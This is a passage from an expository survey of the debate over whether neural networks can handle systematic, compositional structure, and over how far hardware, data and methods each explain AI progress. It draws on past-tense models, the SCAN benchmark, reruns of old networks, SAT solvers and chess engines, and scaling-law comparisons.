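Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had worked with Rumelhart's group, rejected both alternatives. According to Chauvet, he distinguished the conscious use of rules stated in language from the work of an intuitive processor, whose elements do not match the concepts people consciously use. In 1990 he published a method for combining parts in a network without giving each part its own symbol.

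His method represents every word and every role in a sentence as a list of numbers. For example, John could be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). The method puts a word in a role by multiplying each number in the word by each number in the role. John as lover gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and the girl as loved one gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Adding these gives (4, −2, 3, 1), which represents "John loves the girl". Swapping their roles gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the network can distinguish the two sentences.

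No single number in the sum stands for John, but a network can recover the numbers that represent him. It multiplies the first two numbers in the sum by the corresponding numbers for the role of lover, adds the results and halves the total, which gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1. Doing the same with the last two gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2, so the network recovers (1, 2), the pair that represents John.

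Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are not really present in the sum, so they cannot cause anything, and that nothing in connectionism requires a network to use this method. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later pointed out that symbolic AI has the same problem, since a programmer can easily write rules that accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". This is a strong reply because it means that neither paradigm guarantees systematicity without some further assumption about which symbols, rules or weights the system has.

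Other connectionists questioned the first premise. According to Millière, they argued that human thought is less regular than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and that holding networks to a higher standard than people is unfair. Experiments could at least measure how regular human thought is and whether networks are less regular.

### Generalising outside the training range

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had studied under Pinker, looked for simple tasks that would expose the networks' lack of variables. In experiments published in 1998, he trained networks to copy even numbers written in binary, using pairs such as 1010 → 1010 and 0100 → 0100. Most people who see these examples copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks typically answered 1110.

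This happened because the learning rule leaves a weight unchanged when its input is zero. In binary, even numbers end in 0, so the input unit for the last digit was off throughout training, and the weights leading from it never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to stay off. Adding hidden layers did not help, and more training on even numbers would not have helped either.

A design that applies the same weights at every position helps, because whatever the network learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Convolutional networks, used mostly for images, share weights this way. Marcus had found a real limit of one family of networks. He did not claim that it covered every network, and he accepted that some could represent variables.

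In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants seem to pick up abstract patterns. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first syllable repeats at the end. They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern and some in a different one such as "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment looked longer towards the unfamiliar pattern. A standard network of the time could not recognize the pattern in new syllables, because it had a separate input unit for each syllable and training had not adjusted the weights for the new ones.

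Connectionists quickly produced networks that could recognise the patterns in new syllables. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman did this by first training a network to judge whether one syllable was the same as the next. Marcus objected that this earlier training had supplied the rule. The objection has some merit, but infants also have months of experience before they enter a laboratory, so the disagreement was partly about how much prior training is fair. Marcus later made similar arguments about image generators and large language models.

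### The SCAN test

By 2018 networks could translate between languages, but it was unclear whether they had learned to combine words or relied mainly on having seen similar sentences. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test called SCAN to find out. It contains 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language, and the network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "twice" repeats the phrase before it. So "jump left twice and walk" becomes turn left, jump, turn left, jump, walk.

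Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks much like the one in the past-tense retest. Their results depended on how they divided the commands between training and testing.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | over 99% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | about 21% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | about 90% |
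| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | about 1% |

Lake and Baroni's most striking result was a clear failure of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Their networks had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice", but could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many different sequences.

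The failure on "jump" did not last long. In 2019 Yuanpeng Li and colleagues reached about 99% with a network that processed the meanings of words separately from their order. The training commands were the same, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. Their network still failed on longer sequences. The next year Xinyun Chen and colleagues scored 100% on every split, including length, by training a network to operate a symbolic machine with a stack for storing partial results. This system combined the two paradigms, so the result could count in favor of either.

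Networks can also improve without built-in rules for combining parts. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2021 that ordinary transformers did much better after changes to details such as how they encode position and when training stops. On COGS, a harder test in which networks work out the meaning of English-like sentences, accuracy rose from 35% to 81%. So the original low score understated what the existing design could do. Millière similarly concludes from this line of work that networks with suitable architecture and training can do well on these tests without such rules.

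Large language models can solve SCAN with very few examples if someone shows them how to break up a command. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model 14 worked examples that first divided a long command into shorter ones. It scored at least 99% on every split, compared with 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. SCAN had been public for years, so having test questions in the training data might have helped, but that can't easily explain such a large difference between two ways of prompting the same model.

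### Learning to combine parts through practice

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023. This time they used a standard transformer and changed only its training, which consisted of a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. A word might mean a red circle in one task and something else in the next, so memorising word meanings was useless. The network could succeed only by working out each grammar from a few examples and applying it to new combinations. This method is called meta-learning, because training on many tasks teaches the system how to learn a new one.

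They also tested 25 people with an invented language. Participants saw 14 examples, in which words such as "dax" stood for coloured circles and "fep" meant that the circle before it should appear three times. They then interpreted new phrases. About 81% of their answers followed the grammar, compared with about 82% of the network's.

This result is good evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbolic rules to combine parts as well as people do. The same method also reduced errors on SCAN's "jump" commands to below 1%. But it failed completely on the commands with longer action sequences, so the network had not learned to apply rules to sequences of every length. People's accuracy also fell, to about 73%, when an answer had to be longer than any they had seen.

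The network also made mistakes similar to people's. For instance, both tended to match each word to exactly one circle. This similarity is weaker evidence than the network's accuracy, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training tasks. It's also unclear whether the training resembles anything in a child's life. Lake and Baroni trained the network on a huge number of artificial grammars, while the participants had a lifetime of experience with ordinary language. Explaining human systematicity this way would require showing that children get enough of the right kind of practice.

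### Compositional generalisation in 2025

More recent studies suggest that success depends heavily on the range of combinations in the training data. Florian Redhardt and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations as they grew larger and were trained on more data, provided that the data covered enough of the possible combinations. If this holds widely, many of the old failures came from training sets that covered too few combinations. SCAN's "jump" split is an extreme example, because its training set included the word only by itself.

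General-purpose models were less successful in another study from the same year. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues showed systems how to move, reflect or otherwise change shapes on a grid, and then asked them to combine these changes in new ways. A small network with 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method, easily beat GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But a network thousands of times smaller did better because it had practised the right kind of task, so the larger models' shortfall was not due to a lack of size.

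### Do networks work the way people do?

Researchers can also look inside a trained network to see whether it has something like the variables that Pinker, Prince and Marcus thought necessary. Millière reviews evidence that transformers do learn to bind values to variables, but that the variables are only partly independent of their values. In a conventional program, a variable such as "stem" works the same way whatever its value.

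This finding fits neither side of the 1988 argument well. Networks evidently can develop structured representations, contrary to the third premise. But their structure differs from the symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, so it is hard to say that a transformer merely implements a classical symbol system. Millière warns that loosening the definition of a symbol system until transformers fit would make the theory trivial.

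People don't always apply a rule equally well to every value of a variable either. Both people and language models reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible, even if its logical form stays the same. A program that strictly followed rules would not have this bias. Networks may therefore model this aspect of human thought better than classical programs do, although similar errors can have different causes.

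Networks and people still handle invented words differently. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J turns made-up adjectives into nouns by adding "-ness" or "-ity". A rule-based model and one based on analogy with known words predicted its choices equally well where English is regular, but the analogy model did much better where English varies. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words had appeared in its training data. Corkery and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on how many different words follow a pattern and pay little attention to how often each one occurs.

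## Old methods rerun on later hardware and data

Kirov and Cotterell's retest of the past-tense network changed both the design and the data. A more direct test keeps the old method and changes only the resources. Researchers have run versions of this test on neural networks, logic programs and chess engines.

### Vanishing gradients and the lull of the 1990s

By the 1990s connectionists had backpropagation, but it worked poorly in networks with many hidden layers. As the error signal passes back through a unit, the procedure multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the unit's response. Many networks of the time used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, each layer therefore cuts the signal to a quarter of its size or less:

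- After one layer, at most 0.25 remains.
- After five layers, at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.001.
- After ten layers, at most 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.000001.

The weights nearest the input then hardly change. Larger weights do not reliably fix this. If every layer multiplied the signal by 1.5, it would grow 58-fold over ten layers and make training unstable. Large weights also push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. Real layers add up signals from many connections, but the same compounding occurs. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 thesis.

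Many researchers preferred the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. This was a sensible choice given the small datasets of the time. According to Communications of the ACM, Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which quickly became the standard one, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

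### Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks really failed with ordinary backpropagation or just needed more training time. They trained plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Training ran about 40 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

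| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier result was 0.39%, from a more complicated convolutional network. A lead of four images in 10,000 is too small to mean much, but plain networks had at least caught up with methods developed to replace them. Training the best network on an ordinary processor would have taken more than six months.

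The training data grew along with the compute. Before every pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Earlier work gives some idea of how much this helped. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues trained a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units. Its error was 1.6% when trained on the original images and 0.7% when trained on warped ones. The bigger networks and longer training of 2010 roughly halved the error again.

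The method had also changed a little since 1986. Cireşan and colleagues used a steeper response curve, with a slope of up to 1.14, and starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a typical weight of about 0.029. In the nine-layer network, each unit sends signals to 1,000 others, and 1,000 contributions of random sign add up to about 32 times the size of one. Each layer initially multiplies the error signal by roughly 32 × 0.029 × 1.14, or about 1, which keeps the signal from vanishing or exploding. In the same year, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a general rule for choosing starting weights on this principle.

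In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the experimenters, credited the record mainly to computing power. This is plausible, since researchers in the 1990s could have warped images or adjusted starting weights but could not have waited for the training to finish. But a 1986 program would not necessarily have done as well if someone had left it running.

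### AlexNet

Recognizing digits is an easy test. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry's five best guesses left out the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The contest gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs, so the data cannot explain much of AlexNet's lead over its rivals. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had learned from additional photographs, but a single network trained only on the contest photographs had an error rate of 18.2%, still well ahead of the runner-up. The amount of data does help explain the timing, because AlexNet had 60 million weights, far too many to train well on the small image collections of the 1990s.

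Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. If each card was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, as in the digit experiments, training on one ordinary processor would have taken more than a year.

The contribution of the new techniques is harder to estimate. The team measured a few of them by leaving them out. One way of rescaling the units' outputs lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a change in how the network summarised neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3. They gave no such figure for dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them, but they reported substantial overfitting without it. AlexNet's hidden units also used a function that returns zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 whenever a unit is on, so it does not shrink the error signal. In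 a smaller test, a network using this function reached a given training error six times faster than one using an S-shaped curve, a speedup like that from a faster computer.

AlexNet's basic design was a much larger version of the convolutional networks of the 1980s, which fits the view that the old approach lacked resources. But nobody trained a network of the same size with only the techniques of 1989 as a control, so it is unknown how far short that network would have fallen.

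### The 1989 digit reader

In 2022, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy ran a cleaner comparison on a much smaller system by rebuilding the convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, and Karpathy's took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images appear to be lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. His copy misread 4.09% of the test images, compared with 5% in 1989.

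He then kept the network the same size and updated how it learned. A modern measure of error raised the test error slightly, to 4.38%, and a newer rule for adjusting the weights lowered it to 3.59%. Randomly shifting the images by up to one pixel helped most, lowering the error to 2.19%. Dropout and the newer response function lowered it to 1.59%. These changes would have lengthened training on the Sun from three days to almost twelve. Separately, he trained the network on about seven times as many images.

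| Learning method | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Researchers could clearly have improved the 1989 method on the computers of their day, and they mainly lacked the know-how. More passes through the same images alone made little difference. More images helped but required more compute. Karpathy's run of the 1989 method on 50,000 images took 100 passes, about 30 times as many image presentations as the original training, so the Sun workstation would have needed around three months.

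The table also shows that the credit due to methods and to data depends on which is added first, so no single split is correct. If the modern methods come first, they remove 61% of the errors and the extra data removes 21% of the rest. If the data comes first, it removes 33% and the methods remove 54% of the rest. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because Karpathy reported single runs and did not report using a separate set of images to choose settings.

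Karpathy also tried a tiny vision transformer, a kind of design that now rivals convolutional networks on large image collections, but at this scale it did worse than the 1989 design. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, told chip designers that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware". The rerun supports this for the larger networks that came later, but better methods improved the digit reader more than a faster computer alone could have.

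### A network without convolution

Before training begins, a convolutional network already has a useful assumption built in, that a feature that matters in one part of an image probably matters elsewhere. A plain network lacks this assumption, and would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested whether enough data and compute could make up for the missing assumption.

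When trained only on each task's own training images, the plain networks did badly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best one got 75.4% right, compared with 93.2% for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. On the photographs from AlexNet's contest, the scores were 31.7% for the plain network and 69.7% for ResNet18.

Bachmann and colleagues then trained plain networks on about 12 million labelled photographs before adapting them to each task. The largest classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 43.3% of the contest photographs. Averaging its predictions over 100 differently cropped copies of each photograph raised the second figure to 51.5%. The preliminary training took about 100 hours on one graphics card and, by a rough count, used more than ten times AlexNet's training compute. Yet a single AlexNet had classified about 59% of the contest photographs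 correctly in 2012. AlexNet used larger versions of the photographs, so the comparison is inexact, but convolution evidently substituted for a great deal of data and compute.

The results depended on randomly cropping, flipping and blending the training images, not just on the amount of data. A plain network that had seen all 12 million photographs scored 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with these changes and 69.9% without them. The networks also had modern components, such as connections that skip layers, so this was not strictly an old method.

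The errors kept falling predictably as compute grew, so Bachmann and colleagues had not found the ceiling of plain networks. They concluded that scale can compensate for a poorly suited design. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but for the contest photographs it is still a prediction, because their best network did much worse than ResNet18.

### Old SAT solvers on new machines

Faster computers can't improve the results of every symbolic program. MYCIN would run faster on a modern machine but recommend the same antibiotics. Programs that search can benefit more, because they can use the extra speed to examine more possibilities.

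In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The averages below cover three old and three new solvers.

| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

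The old software solved 53 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. Modern solvers contain methods that help mainly when the machine is fast enough. For instance, the winner of a 2019 solver competition solved only 77 problems on the old computer.

The averages hide large differences between the old solvers. Grasp, a 1996 program by Marques-Silva and Sakallah, solved 73 problems on the old Pentium and 76 on the new computer, so twenty years of hardware improvements barely helped it. Siege went from 37 to 93, which took it from the weakest of the three old solvers to the strongest. Someone using the Pentium results to choose which solver to develop for faster computers would have passed it over.

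The result also depends on which solvers are compared. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, the two mixed combinations tie at 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues looked for problems that were neither too hard for old programs nor too easy for new ones, and warned that other sets might give different results.

### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess progress can be measured more finely because Elo ratings quantify the gap between players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. In the online post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that the modern program Stockfish would play at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years after that, ran on a supercomputer. Hippke also found that slow hardware weakened chess programs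 based on neural networks more.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then offered prizes of up to $10,000 for the reverse experiment in a post titled *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* If programmers had mainly tuned their programs for faster machines, new software would have little advantage on old machines, and testing only on modern hardware would overstate progress in methods.

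Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times more compute to match the newer one. When he slowed the newer version down instead, it matched the older one with about a thirtieth of the compute. He checked the second figure with only ten games, but the similar factors suggest that the newer version was not just better adapted to fast machines. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period, enough to close 30% to 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on which ratings he used.

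Over a longer period, hardware seemed to matter less. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a period Pentium. Hippke put it at about 2,689 on a modern processor, while Stockfish 13 reached 3,630. Hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish, or 23%. Rebel drew 18 of its 1,911 games against Stockfish and lost the rest.

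That 23% depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The modern processor gave Rebel roughly 200 times more compute, and Stockfish could match Rebel on modern hardware using about an 800th of the time per move. Counted in doublings of compute, the hardware gain is about 7.6 and the software gain about 9.6, a much more even split than 23% to 77%. Rating points understate the hardware gain because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the one before. In tests of one program, going from 8,000 to 16,000 positions per move added 237 points, while going from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

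### How much new methods depend on scale

Researchers usually measure improvements in neural network methods by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to published results from 230 models. They estimated that by 2023, matching a given level of performance took about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012.

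In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old designs to look for the source of this gain. The oldest was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and has a memory path that lets error signals travel back over many steps without vanishing. They compared it with a modern transformer and with a transformer stripped of most improvements made since 2017. All the models were small, with at most 29 million weights.

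At the smallest scale tested, all the changes together cut the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from each change on its own gave 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, the reducible part of the error fell by about 19% in the transformer and 14% in the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute than the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times more to reach a higher one. The stripped-down transformer improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one.

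Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023 and estimated a total 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If this estimate is right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods came from a few ideas that became more valuable as companies spent more on compute.

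The evidence that the savings grow is fairly good within the range tested, but the total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two rates of improvement by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Estimates of the transformer's share also vary widely. Ho and colleagues put its saving at about sevenfold in an early version of their study, while Gundlach and colleagues quote sixtyfold from the same work.

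There is often no general answer to whether resources or methods removed a shortfall, because the benefit of each depends on the other. The transformer would have helped a researcher far less with the computers of 2012 than with those of 2023, and a company that had spent its 2023 budget on LSTMs instead would probably have got much less for its money.

### Choosing and tuning with hindsight

People who rerun an old method know whether it later succeeded. They chose backpropagation and convolution because deep learning had already succeeded, or was starting to, and nobody has a comparable list of abandoned methods that failed again on modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues left several older SAT solvers out of their main comparison after the best of them solved fewer than 20 of the 200 problems on a modern machine. Twenty years of hardware improvements only raised the number solved by one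 of these, satz, from seven to nine. Practical obstacles also limit which methods can be rerun. Fichte and colleagues could not run another once-successful solver because it depended on obsolete system software.

Researchers who rerun old methods also know more about how to tune them. Cireşan and colleagues could draw on two decades of experience with activation functions and initial weights. Gundlach and colleagues adapted an LSTM recipe that called for dropout, but they omitted dropout because their networks did much better without it on large amounts of text. A researcher in 1990 would have had to discover such things by trial and error, with each trial taking days.

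A rerun can also understate an old method's potential, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap between the two or even change how fast LSTMs improve. Similarly, people long believed that the simplest training rule was much worse than newer ones for transformers, until careful tuning nearly eliminated the difference.

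A fairer experiment would list the methods in use at some past date, pick a sample without regard to their later success, and give each the same modern hardware, data and tuning effort. Researchers would need such an experiment to estimate how often extra resources make a failing method succeed. The existing reruns show that this can happen, as it did for plain networks on digits and for siege, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it was from the standpoint of a funder in 1990.

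## Whether small-scale results predict large-scale results

Without the hardware of 2020, a funder in 1990 could only compare small systems and hope that the better one would stay ahead as both grew. Researchers have since tested this by training the same designs at many sizes, and found that some rankings held while others reversed.

### Scaling laws and crossing curves

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. The usual form is

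L(N) = E + A·N^(−a)

L is the error, and N is the amount of whatever grows, such as the number of training examples. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large N becomes. The multiplier A sets the starting level of the rest of the error, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. With an exponent of 0.25, sixteen times as much data halves the error above E.

E is the closest thing in the formula to a ceiling, because it is the error a design approaches as its resources grow without limit. Some of that error may remain under any design, since even a perfect model could not always predict the next word of a novel.

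Suppose method A has an error of N^(−0.10) and method B has an error of 10·N^(−0.25). In the last column, method B also has an irreducible error of 0.12.

| N | Method A | Method B | Method B with irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

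Suppose that at scale N, method A's error is N^(−0.10) and method B's is 10·N^(−0.25). When N is 10,000, method B's error is about two and a half times method A's, and most people would drop method B. But its error falls faster as N grows. The two errors are equal when N^0.15 = 10, which is when N is about 4.6 million. When N is 100 million, method B is clearly better.

A careful researcher would therefore compare slopes as well as levels. Without irreducible error, method B's error falls in a straight line with a slope of 0.25 on a graph with logarithmic axes. Adding the irreducible error prevents method B from ever overtaking method A, but only lowers its average slope between 100 and 10,000 to 0.23. Ordinary measurement noise could easily hide the difference between those slopes. Someone who extended the 0.23 slope to 100 million would predict an error of 0.13 and choose method B, whose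 true error there is 0.22.

A plateau can also make a design look more limited than it is. Researchers often predict a language model's error with a formula that has one term for model size and another for data, each with its own exponent. If they enlarge the model without adding data, the data term stays constant and looks just like irreducible error, so they may mistake a shortage of text for the ceiling of the design.

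Laws fitted to smaller models can predict the performance of larger models of the same design very well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) fitted a law to English-to-German models in which only one half of the network grew, either the half that reads the English sentence or the half that writes the German translation. The law almost perfectly predicted the errors of larger models in which both halves grew. Comparing different designs is harder because it requires an extrapolation for each design, and either one can be wrong.

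### A thousand times more text

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill studied a simple task that matters for grammar checkers, choosing between commonly confused words such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers without hand labeling, but earlier researchers had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained several simple learning programs on them, including a perceptron, and tested the programs on *Wall Street Journal* articles.

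*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, reports that accuracy kept rising by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. The worst program did better with about 20 million words than the best program did with one million. The paper also plots the results only up to one million words, and remarks that this graph might lead people to expect only minor gains from more text.

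The ranking changed too. A program that only counted which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours was among the best with a million words of text and the worst with a billion, while the program that started out worst improved a great deal. The counting program probably had little left to learn, since it ignored everything except the adjacent words. Taking a vote among three programs also improved the results with little text but made them slightly worse with the most text.

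Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one program, winnow, still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that the program had never met in training, so more text might fix the problem. In 42%, the program's features did not contain the information it needed, as with "It's like you're king of the hill", so more text would not help. The other 1% were mistakes in the newspaper. Sorting errors by cause distinguishes a shortage of data from a limit of the design much better than an accuracy score can. However, the errors in the 42% came from a limit of programs that looked at a few nearby words, which later networks that read the whole sentence do not share.

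### Transformers and convolutional networks on images

In Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader, a tiny vision transformer did worse than the old convolutional design. Vision transformers also did worse than convolutional networks on photographs at first. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. When they trained the transformer on 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and their large transformer did worse than a smaller one.

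Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained transformers and convolutional networks on parts of a private Google collection of 303 million images. With 9 million images, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about the same compute. With 90 million or more, it did better. On the full collection, transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The researchers explained that the assumptions built into convolution help when data is scarce, but that with enough data a network can learn the relevant patterns without them.

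Many researchers took this to mean that transformers scale better than convolutional networks in general. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pointing out that many of the comparisons had used ResNet, an old convolutional design, and that nobody had trained a convolutional network with as much compute as the best transformers. So they trained a newer design, NFNet, on about four billion images and compared its results with published results for transformers.

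| Network | Type | Training time (TPU-v4 core hours) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

These scores are practically equal. The times are less certain, because Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' times themselves, and because engineers had optimised NFNet for this chip and it runs less efficiently on others.

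The 2020 reversal held for the networks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared, but it was weak evidence about convolution in general, because a better convolutional design closed the gap three years later.

### Ten designs from tiny to extra large

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 language models of ten designs, from about 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same collection of web text. The table gives the errors of four designs in predicting text, where lower is better.

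| Design | Tiny | Base | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.45 |

The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search that adds convolutions to the ordinary transformer, was slightly ahead of it at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. The lead of 0.02 could be noise, so the lightweight convolution is a better example of how small-scale results can mislead. It was almost level with the transformer as a tiny model and far behind as an extra-large one. Mixture of softmaxes, a transformer with a more elaborate output stage, stayed ahead at every size, but its largest version needed about 75% more compute to process the same text.

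Tay and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not always the best at a given size. Their comparison may have somewhat favored it, because all ten designs used training settings that closely followed those of an earlier project built on ordinary transformers. Some of the other designs may have scaled badly because nobody had found the right settings for them.

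### Rankings that held

Results from small models correctly predicted that transformers would outperform the older LSTMs at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both on the same text. LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but they predicted later words less well.

This result is more convincing than a ranking alone because it suggests a reason for the difference. An LSTM must store everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier word. That handicap should remain as both networks grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage had grown to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, so a small-scale comparison would have been enough to identify the better architecture but would have greatly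 underestimated its advantage.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small experiments lead to the right choice of text for training a larger language model. They trained transformers of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 text collections, with three random starts, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small models also produced the better models at the largest size.

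Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Predictions based on models with 150 million weights were correct for about 80% of the pairs, while guessing would be right for half. The largest models had about seven times as many weights and used roughly 44 times as much training compute. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small sizes and extrapolating them, but none predicted better than simply ranking the datasets by their results at one small size, using the same amount of compute.

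In principle, the fitted laws should have been more accurate than a ranking at one size, because they can be used to predict where curves will cross. The curves did often cross, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. On most tests, the scores of identical billion-parameter models with different random starts could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Extrapolation errors apparently cancelled out whatever the fitted laws gained by following the trend.

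An 80% success rate is useful to a company choosing its training text. It gives less reason to trust small-scale comparisons between paradigms, because every model in the study was a transformer and the increase in scale was modest. A funder in the 1960s had to compare systems that shared neither a design nor a measure of error, and the increase in compute that eventually mattered was much larger.

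### Emergent abilities

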